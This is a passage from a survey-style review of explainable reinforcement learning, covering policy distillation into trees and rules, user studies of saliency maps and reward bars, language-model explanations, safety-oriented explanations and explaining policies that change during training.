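2. It draws a training set from the labelled states, picking costly states more often, and trains a tree on it.
3. It runs the new tree, labels the states that the tree visits with the network's actions and adds them to the data.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and keeps the tree that performs best.

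The weight of each state in step 2 is the most that a single mistake could cost there:

$$w(s) = V^\pi(s) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

For a greedy network, this weight equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. The robot's ledge has a weight of 19 and the empty corridor 0.3, so VIPER picks a recorded ledge state about 63 times as often as a recorded corridor state. A small tree can then use its few branches where mistakes would lose a lot of reward. But VIPER has the same weakness as HIGHLIGHTS. If the network's value estimates wrongly indicate that a state is safe, the tree gets little training there.

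VIPER produced a 769-node tree that played Pong perfectly from readings for the ball and paddle instead of an image. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart. The tree for HalfCheetah had 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to take in, and still scored slightly less than the network (4,014 compared with 4,189). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that VIPER's trees are also not the best possible for their size.

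### Rules with a limit on lost return

Garrido-Merchán turns networks into programs in Prolog, a language based on logical rules. The program goes down a list of rules and follows the first one that applies. In a small game where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal, the agent follows the path to the goal if there is one, otherwise picks up the key if it is standing on it, otherwise walks to the key, and so on.

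Each program comes with a certificate, a calculated limit on how far its return can differ from the network's. The standard limit treats every disagreement as the worst possible mistake:

$$|J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S)| \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_T$ is the network when it always takes its most probable action, and $\pi_S$ is the program. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, and $\epsilon$ is how often the network and the program choose different actions in the states that the network visits. In this game $\gamma$ and $R_{\max}$ are both 0.99. For fully trained networks $\epsilon$ was 5%, which gives a limit of about 990. This limit is useless because the best possible return is 0.81.

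The new certificate counts only what each disagreement costs:

$$|J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S)| \le \sum_{s \in D} \frac{d(s)\,\big|A^{\pi_S}(s,a_T)\big|}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $D$ is the set of states where the network and the program disagree, and $d(s)$ is how often the network visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. $A^{\pi_S}(s,a_T)$ is the advantage of the network's action $a_T$ if the program makes all later choices. This limit was 0.073, the same as the actual difference. The limit was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the old one.

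The 0.073 was a gain in these runs, because the program did better than the network it copied. The calculation also needs the exact rules of the environment and a list of all 16,944 reachable states, so it wouldn't work for a robot on a real street.

Rules also become unwieldy as the number of readings grows. Rules that compare single readings with fixed thresholds can only approximate a slanted boundary between two actions with small steps. Garrido-Merchán proves that the number of steps grows in proportion to $B^{d-1}$ for $d$ readings with $B$ intervals each. For LunarLander, which has eight readings, 12 intervals per reading would make $B^{d-1}$ equal to $12^7$, or about 36 million. On two simpler control tasks, ordinary decision trees and VIPER's trees scored higher than the rule lists in all fifteen runs, though the paper describes the result on one of the tasks as a match.

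### Regions with simple formulas

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the state space into regions around central points instead of using thresholds. Each state belongs to the region with the nearest centre (a Voronoi partition), and each region has a linear formula for the action. The method starts with one region. After fitting the formulas, it uses the *critic*, the network that estimated Q-values during training, to value the formulas' actions in states far from their region's centre. It then places new centres among the states with the lowest values.

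They compared this with placing new centres at random, over 20 runs per task:

| Task | Network's return | Critic-guided return | Formulas | Random return | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal past a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Driving up a hill | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Walking on two legs | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

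The critic greatly reduced the number of formulas, but the walker's return was still 28% below the network's. The method also looks for low values, which don't always indicate harmful mistakes. A robot already sliding into the pit has a low value whatever it does, so an extra formula there wouldn't help. Subtracting the value of the formula's action from that of the network's action would separate such states from those where the formula makes a harmful mistake.

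The hill-driving policy is readable because it has only three formulas, one of which is full power to the right. The walker's policy has over a hundred regions in a 24-dimensional state space, which makes it unreadable, and Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight.

### Same actions, same return, same reasons

A surrogate that matches a policy's actions does not necessarily explain the policy, because choosing the same actions, earning the same return and acting for the same reasons are different things.

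Bastani and colleagues prove that a surrogate can agree with the original policy more often than another surrogate does and still earn less reward. Their example is a corridor with the agent in the middle. With ten squares on each side, the best policy walks left and steps down one square before the end, earning 33 points. A surrogate that always goes left matches the best policy on ten of the eleven squares it visits, but it misses the step down and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right matches the best policy only on the last square, yet it can earn 32.5 points from a second reward at that end.

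This also happened in practice when Garrido-Merchán edited programs copied from undertrained networks, keeping an edit only if it raised the exact return. Fourteen of the fifteen programs reached the best possible return and outperformed their networks, but they are poor descriptions of those networks because they agreed with them only about 71% of the time.

A surrogate that matches every recorded action and earns the same return as the network may still not choose actions for the same reasons. Suppose the network responds only to the battery, as the developer feared, and in the recordings the battery was low on every icy day and no other day. The surrogate *if there is ice, take LONG* would match every recorded action and earn the same return, but it would wrongly predict the detour on an icy day with a full battery. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error, but varying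 the ice and battery readings independently would.

A surrogate that agreed with the network on every possible combination of readings would show which readings the action depends on, but not how the network gets from them to the action. In a larger version of the key-and-door game, a typical Prolog program had nine rules, such as "navigate toward the key". That rule calls a shortest-path search that the programmer wrote, and nobody has shown that the network contains one. Without retraining, the program performed about as well as the network on larger and smaller grids. So did trees that used the same kind of description, while trees that used fixed grid coordinates scored zero. According to the paper's introduction, the coordinate trees matched the network on the original grid, but they scored 0.61 and 0.51 there, compared with the network's 0.97. The experiment shows that rules generalise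 when they use a good vocabulary, but a person supplied that vocabulary.

### Letting the surrogate take over

Bastani and colleagues intended their trees to replace the network. Once a tree controls the robot, it is the policy rather than a surrogate, so it can disagree with the old network and still be a correct explanation. Its value then depends on whether it controls the robot well and whether people or programs can check it.

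Programs can check trees much faster than they can check networks. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the readings in Pong could change before the action changed. This took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network, an existing tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

They also trained a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong against a wall. Both the tree and the network it copied had perfect scores over 50 games. But a checking program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The network didn't make this mistake, so the two policies behaved differently despite their equal scores. They added one node to the tree, ran the check again and proved that the corrected tree never loses. They had no comparable way to rule out other mistakes by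 the network.

A tree copied from a robot that relies on its battery may rely on the battery too, but a developer can see that branch and change it. The tree loses some performance on harder tasks, and if the company retrains the network, someone has to extract and check a new tree. Replacing the network also doesn't explain its past actions. An investigator who wants to know why the robot drove past the pit last winter still has to examine the old network, because the tree may have produced a different action.

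## Whether explanations are faithful and help people

How much an explanation helps people does not depend only on how well it matches the policy. VIPER's tree for the simulated running robot performs almost as well as the network, but it is so large that it would do little to help a person predict the robot's next move. The rule *if there is ice, take LONG* is wrong when the delivery robot's battery is nearly empty, yet a customer who learns it will predict most icy trips correctly. Saying that an explanation "works" could mean that it matches the policy, helps people predict the agent, helps them choose or correct agents better, or makes them feel satisfied or trusting, and each of these claims needs its own test.

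### A test for each claim

Testing fidelity doesn't require human participants. The tester uses the explanation to predict the policy's actions in states that weren't used to produce the explanation, and counts how often the predictions are correct. Some of these should be edited states, such as ice with a full battery, because two possible causes may always occur together in recorded trips. If the explanation names a cause, the tester can also change that cause and see whether the action changes.

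Testing whether an explanation helps people predict an agent's actions requires two groups, one with the explanation and one without, to make predictions for the same new states. Some of those states should be ones where the obvious guess is wrong. For example, most people would expect a robot to avoid a pit when the ground is icy, so their predictions for an ordinary icy morning can't show whether they learned anything from the explanation. The test should also include icy mornings when the battery is nearly empty and the robot doesn't do what most people would expect.

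When an explanation is meant to help people choose or correct agents, the measure is how well they do so. A researcher can count how many people pick the safer of two robots, find a planted fault, or take control before a robot falls. Someone could predict every action of both robots and still pick the wrong one because they don't know how often the robots encounter ice.

Rating scales measure satisfaction directly. Trust should also be calibrated, so a study should compare people's confidence with their accuracy. If ten people are each 90% sure of an answer and six are right, they are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

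Most research includes few of these tests. Among 238 works focused on explainable reinforcement learning, Saulières counts 55 that compared their explanations with another method and 55 that ran a user study, so at least 128 did neither.

### When agreement hides the exceptions

Suppose the robot takes SHORT on 90 dry trips and LONG on 10 icy ones. The rule "always take SHORT" agrees with the policy on 90% of trips but leaves out the effect of ice. This omission shows up in *recall*, which is calculated for each action as the share of the policy's uses of that action that the explanation predicts. The rule's recall is 100% for SHORT and 0% for LONG, an average of 50%.

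Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measured both for written explanations. Their method takes the states in which an agent chose a given action and replaces each reading with a level, such as low or high. It then groups similar states and describes each group by the readings that its most common states share. A template turns these descriptions into a sentence listing the conditions for the action. To test the sentence, the researchers turn the conditions back into rules and use them to choose actions. If a state fits conditions for several actions, they favour the action the agent took most often under those conditions. If it fits none, they use the nearest condition.

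In Mountain Car, a game about driving up a steep hill, rules with two levels per reading matched 88% of the agent's actions, but their average recall was only 63%. Using five levels raised both figures to about 92%. The extra levels improved overall agreement only slightly, but they greatly improved predictions of the less common actions.

The descriptions used only the most common 70% of the states in each group, because fidelity fell sharply when they used every state. Terra and colleagues conclude that the rare states are most likely outliers. But a description keeps only the readings on which all the included states agree, so a few unusual states can leave it almost empty, whether or not they matter. For the delivery robot, leaving out the rare states would probably remove the icy trips down SHORT and barely change the average score.

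The researchers also ran the rules in place of the agent. In a simulation of phone masts with adjustable antennas, rules that matched 80% of the agent's actions earned 10.1 points per episode, while rules that matched 70% earned 10.9, close to the agent's 11.1. As with Garrido-Merchán's edited programs, the less faithful rules performed better.

### Describing an agent without predicting it

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple war game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. One group saw saliency maps, one saw *reward bars* (a bar chart of the agent's decomposed Q-values), one saw both, and one saw neither. Participants predicted each attack before seeing the explanation for it, so an explanation could only help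 them predict later attacks. At the end, they described how the agent chose its targets.

People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Across all groups, reward bars had a significant benefit, while the benefit of saliency maps was smaller and not significant at the usual threshold.

The predictions did not follow this pattern. At three decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. Accuracy also didn't improve over the session. Too much information may be part of the reason, since the group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions and the other three groups on 10 combined.

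The scoring of the descriptions may also explain some of the difference. People got credit for saying that the agent maximises its score, which the reward bars make obvious, and 36 of the 46 who said so had seen the bars. Someone can know this and still be unable to predict which fort the agent will attack next.

The reward bars did help people find a fault that predictions would not have revealed, though only eight people noticed it, all of whom had seen the bars. The agent expected penalties for damaging its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it sometimes attacked at random and hit friendly forts, and its learned values still reflected those mistakes after the random attacks stopped. Its choices looked sensible, so nobody could have found the fault by watching them.

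Saliency maps have a poor record of helping people predict what an agent will do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), which presented Iyer and colleagues' method of masking whole objects, people predicted Pac-Man's moves equally well from the maps and from plain screenshots. They could still tell what the maps showed, scoring 0.81 at matching them to the right game scenes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anderson and colleagues told their own participants that saliency maps were like the places where the AI's eyes fall. Atrey and colleagues tested this kind of interpretation by editing the games and found it unreliable.

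### Adding reasons to a summary

Two studies tested whether people understand an agent better when a summary comes with explanations of single actions.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) added saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, which show important states, of Pac-Man agents. They made the maps by tracing each network's output back through its layers and dividing it among the pixels. Participants compared the performance of two agents and described an agent's strategy. They did significantly better on both tasks with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than with clips of commonly visited states. Adding the maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that it helped people identify what information the agent relied on.

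*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Septon, Huber and colleagues, replaced the maps with reward bars. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a highway and 159 judged Pac-Man agents. Each person saw either important or commonly visited states, with or without the bars. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, they said which one the agent valued more, or that it was indifferent.

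The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. Choosing important states helped only people without bars, and only in Pac-Man. For people with bars, it made no significant difference overall in either game.

Septon and colleagues point to individual cases in which the combination seemed to help. In one, the driver valued speeding up slightly more than changing lanes. People who saw important states with bars identified this preference 55% of the time, compared with 44% for commonly visited states with bars, 26% for important states alone and 18% for commonly visited states alone. The margins of error for the two best groups overlap. In the Pac-Man case, the best group was right 31% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

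Like the original HIGHLIGHTS study, both studies found that clips of important states help people judge Pac-Man agents. Septon and colleagues suggest that the clips made no difference on the highway because driving there involves few distinct behaviours.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether adding reasons for single actions helps, but their participants answered different questions. Reward bars almost display the answer to "Which reward does this agent value more?" The researchers had determined the Pac-Man agents' preferences partly from their Q-values, which the bars show. A participant could therefore answer correctly by finding the tallest bar, without understanding how the agent plays. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. They also showed the bars with still images, while Huber and colleagues had put their saliency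 maps on video, where details are harder to follow. So the results don't establish that reward bars are better than saliency maps in general. In the war game, where people had to predict moves, the bars gave no consistent advantage.

Pierson, in *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, used a wider range of questions. The study had 232 participants, each of whom answered questions about two Ms. Pac-Man agents. They predicted the agents' next moves, identified important areas and risks, and judged the agents' overall ability. Some saw video summaries, others saw explanations built from data about the agents' games, and the rest saw both. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers than the videos, but which explanation helped more depended on the context. (Pierson also wrote *Comparing explanations in RL* (2024) with Arendt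 and colleagues.)

Who views the explanations may also matter. In Anderson's study, 78% of participants had at least ten hours' experience of similar strategy games, and about half studied engineering. Septon and colleagues recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Lage and colleagues had already found that people may reason about rewards in one task and copy earlier examples in another, so an explanation that suits one group or game may not suit another.

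### Confidence without accuracy

The clearest shared finding of these studies is that people's opinions of an explanation poorly predict how much it helps them. In Septon's highway study, the reward bars improved accuracy without changing confidence or satisfaction. In Pac-Man, people rated every type of explanation slightly higher than the baseline, but they rated the bars no higher than the HIGHLIGHTS videos, even though the bars led to better answers. Pierson likewise found that people's reported trust in their assessments did not directly follow their performance.

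In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants saw explanations of a Ms. Pac-Man agent's decisions from one of four methods and had to identify the agent's goal. The test is realistic for developers, because they may need to discover that an agent has learned the wrong goal. Participants did better than random guessing with only one of the methods. They were generally overconfident, and their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they rated the task or how well they said they understood the explanation.

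Much of this evidence comes from a single game, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. But it is enough to show that a satisfaction survey can't replace a test of accuracy, since a developer who picks the explanation users like best could easily pick one that leaves them confident but wrong.

### Fluent text

Language models can turn technical output into readable explanations, but those explanations can be wrong. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, tested seven models on 15 states from each of two games. Each model received the state, the agent's action, the game's rules and a list of feature scores computed by integrated gradients, and had to explain the action. Experts rated each explanation from 0 to 2 for *soundness* and *fidelity*. Soundness is whether the explanation is correct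 about the game and about how the action serves the agent's goal. Fidelity, in this study, is whether it names the features with the highest scores.

In LunarLander, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 for soundness when asked to reason step by step, and the smallest model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, averaged 0.48. Training the LLaMA model on 500 example explanations raised its score to 1.90. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, got full marks on both measures without extra training. Current models are far stronger, so this test can probably no longer distinguish between them.

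However, an explanation could earn full marks for fidelity and still be unfaithful to the policy, because the models were given the feature scores and could simply repeat them correctly. If the scores are misleading, so is the explanation. For example, Shapley values can give ice and battery equal scores even if the delivery robot responds only to its battery. A language model could then write that the robot took LONG because ice makes the pit dangerous and its battery was low. This would be correct about the road and name both top features, but it would misstate the robot's reasons because the robot never used the ice reading.

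Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models mark the LunarLander explanations and took the majority verdict. This verdict matched the experts' soundness marks 76% of the time. Giving every explanation full marks would have matched 75% of the time, because the experts gave full marks to 148 of the 198. The majority verdict identified only 1 of the 12 partly sound explanations and gave full marks to 18% of the unsound ones.

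The judges made some of these errors because of wording, such as treating "corrects" and "counteracts" as opposites. They made others because they tended to overlook the vague parts of an explanation that read well and made a few correct points. When the researchers standardised the wording of the misjudged explanations and removed the correct points, leaving only the vague parts, the judges marked 85% of them as partly sound, as the experts had. This shows that fluent, partly correct text can mislead language models, but the study did not test whether it misleads people. In the SySLLM study, people mostly preferred written summaries to videos but were not significantly more accurate with them.

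A stricter test would give readers only the sentence and ask them to predict the policy's actions in new states, such as ice with a full battery. Terra and colleagues automate part of this test by turning text into rules, but they compare the rules with recorded states rather than edited ones. They write the text with a fixed template because the language models they tried left out some information.

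### What safety explanations need

A person responsible for a robot's safety has to know when it is likely to cause harm and whether its safeguards work. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2025, list five requirements for explanations that serve this purpose:

- They should cover the whole policy.
- They should also explain single decisions.
- People should be able to understand them with little effort, preferably in ordinary language.
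- Tests should confirm that they match the policy.
- They should show how decisions change when someone attacks the agent.

They add that explanations should help developers debug, test and repair a policy. This matters because an explanation could meet all five requirements without helping anyone make a robot safer.

Their own method starts with a CAPS graph of the policy and adds two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future risk. The risk estimate is

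$$Q_{\text{risk}}^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\, c_{t+k} \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big]$$

where $c$ is the cost of breaking a safety rule and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes later costs count for less. If breaking a rule costs 1 and ends the episode, the estimate is the probability of a violation, with later ones discounted.

A state counts as *safety-critical* if an action the policy chooses there has a risk above some threshold. By this definition, the delivery robot's icy fork is not critical, because the robot takes the safe route. Yet an attacker who could force one wrong action there would do a lot of harm. Ranking states by their riskiest available action would include the fork. The graph also averages risk over the states in a node, so, like other policy graphs, it can hide rare dangerous states.

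Shefin and colleagues used the graph to find risky states in a navigation task and made the agent take harmful actions there. Attacking half of these states reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. Comparing this with an attack on randomly chosen states would show how much of the damage came from using the graph to choose them. They then protected the agent with three methods. AdvExRL and RRL-MF each use a separate safety policy that takes over when the estimated risk is high, while SQRL trains one policy for both the task and safety.

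In the user study, 270 people saw the reward and risk estimates for selected states, the CAPS graph, or xSRL's combination of the two. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why it would do so and whether it would succeed. They also judged which of two agents, one protected and one not, was safer.

| Protection | Actions the xSRL graph predicted | Questions right: estimates / graph / both | Chose safer agent: estimates / graph / both |
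|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 34% | 74% / 80% / 81% | 40% / 83% / 70% |
| RRL-MF | 32% | 69% / 40% / 79% | 93% / 90% / 90% |
| SQRL | 32% | 63% / 73% / 72% | 77% / 80% / 83% |

The graphs predicted only about a third of the protected agents' actions, yet people who used them answered most questions correctly. Participants may have gotten some answers from videos they also watched, in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded. The risk estimates were not very accurate either, with errors of 43% to 63% for four of the five agents tested. Only the fifth agent's error was below 33.5%, the upper limit stated in the paper's introduction.

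Shefin and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of explanation works best. For protected agents, they report 77.4% correct answers with the combination and 73.7% with the graph alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The 40% for RRL-MF is also inconsistent with that average, which would be 64.5% if the 40% were right. For unprotected agents, the combination and the graph alone both scored 60.37%.

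The AdvExRL results show why asking people questions about an agent can't replace testing their decisions. Among people who saw only the estimates, those judging the AdvExRL agent answered the most questions correctly. But only 12 of those 30 people identified it as safer than the unprotected agent, fewer than the 15 expected by chance.

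## The assumption that the policy is fixed

The usual definition of a post hoc explanation, which *TREX* also uses, assumes that the agent has finished learning. Milani and colleagues do have a class for explanations of the learning process, but Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) object in *Unveiling the Black Box* that most existing methods explain only fully trained policies and so can't show how a behaviour developed.

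### Two robots with the same policy

The argument behind this objection is that different training histories can end in the same policy. An explainer that receives only the policy gives the same answer whichever history produced it, so it can't determine how a behaviour arose.

Suppose two delivery robots learn their Q-values by moving each estimate a small part of the way towards every new return $G$:

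$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[G - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.05, and both robots value LONG on ice at 6. One robot starts with an estimate of 10 for SHORT on ice, so it takes SHORT and falls into the pit, for a return of −2. This lowers the estimate to 9.4. After eight falls in a row, the estimate is 5.96 and the robot switches to LONG. The other robot starts with an estimate of 0 for SHORT on ice. It always picks the action with the higher estimate, so it never tries SHORT there.

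Both robots now take LONG on ice and SHORT on dry ground, and drive identically everywhere else. Changing the ice reading changes the route of both. A decision tree that imitates one robot imitates the other equally well, and if a simulator forces them down SHORT on ice, they fall equally often. But only the robot that fell learned from experience that SHORT is dangerous. The other avoids SHORT because of a number a programmer typed in, and would do so even if SHORT were safe.

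The first premise is hard to dispute, because the same calculation on the same input gives the same result, apart from any randomness in the method. The second is easier to question, because two large networks trained separately will almost never match in every possible state. But an explainer doesn't check every possible state. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) presents policies that behave identically in their environment, with the same probability of every move from one state to the next. A program confirmed the match by checking these probabilities exactly. The policies behaved differently only when the environment changed, so an explainer would have to query unusual states to tell them apart.

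This argument applies only to claims about where the behaviour came from. The statement "The robot took LONG because of the ice reading" is still correct for both robots.

### What weights and values can reveal

Many explainers have access to more than the policy's choices. For example, the robots' Q-values for SHORT on ice are 5.96 for one and 0 for the other. If every estimate starts at 0, a value of exactly 0 is good evidence that the robot never tried the action.

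This objection is correct but incomplete. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* supports it, because saliency methods gave different feature attributions for policies that behaved identically. But a difference inside two networks doesn't show which experiences caused it. The programmer could have started the cautious robot at 5.96, and then even the Q-values would match. In a neural network, training on one state also shifts the estimates for others, so the value of an untried action doesn't stay at its starting point.

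Values can still preserve useful traces of training. The agent in Anderson's war game predicted penalties for hitting its own side because it had done so during random attacks in training. The network's values suggest this explanation only to someone who knows about the random attacks, and a record of training is needed to confirm it.

### Does an auditor need the history?

An auditor might reply that none of this matters for a robot that has stopped learning. If the company promises not to change the network, the two robots pose the same risk on the street, and eight past falls make neither of them safer. The auditor needs to know what the policy does in each state and how often each state occurs.

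This is right for a frozen policy that the auditor can test thoroughly. In practice, nobody can test every state, and the training history helps the auditor choose which ones to test. If a robot never drove on ice during training, its policy can only extrapolate to icy roads, so an auditor with limited time should test those first.

The reply also fails once the robot resumes learning. Suppose the city fences off the pit, so that an icy trip down SHORT now always succeeds and returns 10, and the company makes both robots try SHORT occasionally. After one safe trip, the estimate of the robot that fell rises from 5.96 to 6.16, above LONG's 6, so it goes back to SHORT. The robot that never tried SHORT starts with an estimate of 0 and needs 18 safe trips to pass 6. The two had identical policies before the change, and most people would probably expect the robot with eight falls to be more reluctant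 to take SHORT.

Learning also makes explanations go out of date. Goel and colleagues studied this with an agent that learns to attack a simulated computer network. They tracked its *temporal-difference error*, which measures how far an estimate is from what the next step suggests it should have been:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the next state. At two points during training, a simulated defender disabled the attack action that was working best at the time. The first action disabled was a probe that checks whether a machine runs Linux. The average error rose about sevenfold, but the total reward dipped only briefly because the agent found other ways to attack. A summary made before the change would have named a tactic that no longer worked, and someone watching only the reward might not have noticed the change.

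A second type of defender kept restoring compromised machines, each with a probability of 0.3. With this defender, the errors stayed high throughout training, and the reward fell to 60–70% of its usual level. In such an environment, a summary might never stay accurate for long.

An explanation can remain correct about an old version of the policy, so developers should label each explanation with the checkpoint it describes and repeat the fidelity tests after every update. They could also use DISAGREEMENTS to see where the old and new versions act differently.

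### Describing a change and explaining it

Saving checkpoints throughout training seems to solve the problem, because an explainer can then study the policy as it develops. But a series of explanations shows what changed, not why. One update of a network can be written as

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, D_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the set of weights at checkpoint $t$, $D_t$ is the experience used for the update, and $U$ is the learning algorithm, including its settings and random choices. Checkpoints preserve the weights but not the experience.

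Suppose the robot takes SHORT on ice in Monday's checkpoint and LONG in Tuesday's. It may have fallen on SHORT several times, or the city may have cleared the detour and made LONG faster. Either would produce the switch. The Q-values could show whether SHORT's estimate fell or LONG's rose, but a fall in SHORT's estimate could still come from accidents or from long delays.

To explain the switch, a developer has to name a cause and say what would have happened without it. A developer who suspects the falls can restart training from Monday's checkpoint, leave out the falls and see whether the robot still switches. Because training involves chance, this takes several runs with the falls and several without. Most of the tools researchers have built for studying training don't run this kind of test.

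### Saliency maps at two stages of training

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, compared saliency maps for half-trained and fully trained agents. They used Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on the network's last image-processing layer instead of on the pixels. This layer consists of several grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. The method measures how strongly each grid affects the chosen action, then adds the grids together with those weights:

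$$w_k^a = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial h^a}{\partial L^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^a = \mathrm{ELU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^a L^k\Big)$$

Here $h^a$ is the network's raw score for action $a$, $L^k$ is the $k$-th grid, $Z$ is the number of positions in it, and $M^a$ is the finished map. The ELU function keeps positive values and compresses negative ones.

The fully trained agents had seen at least 40 million frames. The half-trained ones had seen 20 million, or 500,000 in the easier game of Pong. One of the researchers played an episode of each game and picked frames from it by hand, so they wouldn't favour either agent's style of play. Both agents then processed the same frames.

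In Pong, the half-trained agent followed the ball with its paddle at every step, and its maps highlighted the ball. It averaged about 15 points per game. The fully trained agent scored a perfect 21 by repeating one shot that its opponent couldn't return, then retreating to a corner. The researchers conclude that it mostly waited to use this shot and didn't react to the ball. In BeamRider, a space shooting game, both agents wasted their torpedoes at the start of each level, so the extra training had improved the score without correcting this mistake.

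These comparisons show that longer training can replace one strategy with another, but not how this happened. A single map of the finished agent would not reveal the change. The clearest evidence for the repeated shot comes from watching the agent play rather than from the maps. The paper describes two agents trained for different lengths of time, not two checkpoints of one agent, so some differences could be due to chance.

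The method's limits are clearest in the submarine game Seaquest. The agent never learned to surface for air, and its maps showed no strong response to the oxygen bar. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that it may never have connected an empty bar with the end of the game, perhaps because it explored too little or couldn't relate events that were far apart in time. The maps fit both causes equally well, but more exploration might fix the first, while the second might require a network with a longer memory. Greydanus and colleagues also had to examine the reward, as well as their maps, to find out why weak Ms. Pac-Man agents ignored the ghosts.

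### Learning rules from successive checkpoints

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) replace the maps with rules. They record an agent's states and actions at several checkpoints and describe them with terms that a person supplies, such as "carrying nothing" or "wanted shelf to the north". A program then searches for a short set of rules that accounts for the recorded actions, a technique called *inductive logic programming*. One of the rules found was that a warehouse robot drives forward if it is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north.

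For each action, the researchers compute the share of its uses that the rules predict. They call this measure of recall the *activation rate*. In a warehouse task with two robots and 32 shelves, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Nearly all the improvement came from the action that picks up or puts down a shelf. The rates for moving and turning hardly changed, probably because a robot can reach the same place in many ways. For example, three left turns have the same effect as one right turn.

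The activation rate is an imperfect measure of agreement because it only reflects whether the agent's action is among those the rules allow. Rules that allowed every action in every state would score 100%. The search discourages such rules by listing the actions the agent did not take, but allowing extra actions does not lower the rate.

A second measure, *semantic distance*, compares the actions that two sets of rules give in the same state $c$:

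$$d(c) = 1 - \frac{|A_1(c) \cap A_2(c)|}{|A_1(c) \cup A_2(c)|}$$

Here $A_1(c)$ and $A_2(c)$ are the sets of actions that the rules allow. Suppose the delivery robot's early rules always give SHORT, while its final rules give LONG on ice and SHORT on dry ground. The distance is 1 in an icy state and 0 in a dry one, so it averages 0.25 over ten icy and thirty dry states.

In both multi-agent tasks that the researchers tested, these distances kept changing after the agents' returns had levelled off. They conclude that the policies were still developing. This is plausible, and it would mean that a flat reward curve is a poor sign that a policy has stopped changing. But in the warehouse task, the rules missed more than 70% of the agents' actions, so some of the change in distance may come from the rules rather than the policies. Learning rules twice from separate recordings of the same checkpoint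 would show how much the rules vary when the policy stays the same.

The rates for individual actions can also change because the agent meets different situations. In a game where two agents guard a target from an attacker, the rates for the attacker's upward and downward moves dropped to zero. Veronese and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker rarely moving vertically later in training, because the landmarks usually lay side by side. The drop therefore doesn't show that the attacker became worse at vertical moves.

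### Finding the important weight updates

Ao, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *REVEAL-IT*, look at the updates themselves. They break a household task, such as heating an apple, into subtasks and train the agent on one subtask at a time. After each update, the method draws the policy network as a diagram of nodes and connections, with thicker lines where the weights changed more. It also measures how much the agent improved:

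$$P = R(\text{task}, \pi_t) - R(\text{task}, \pi_{t-1})$$

where $R$ is the expected return on the subtask. A second network learns to predict this improvement from the diagram. A third learns to pick out the smallest part of the diagram that still gives the same prediction, and this part serves as the explanation. The method then uses the predicted improvements to choose the next subtasks.

Late in training, the parts of the network with the largest updates increasingly overlapped with the parts active during testing. Related subtasks, such as opening a microwave and taking an apple out of it, also shared parts of the network. The choice of subtasks changed sensibly, from finding and picking up objects to cleaning and heating them.

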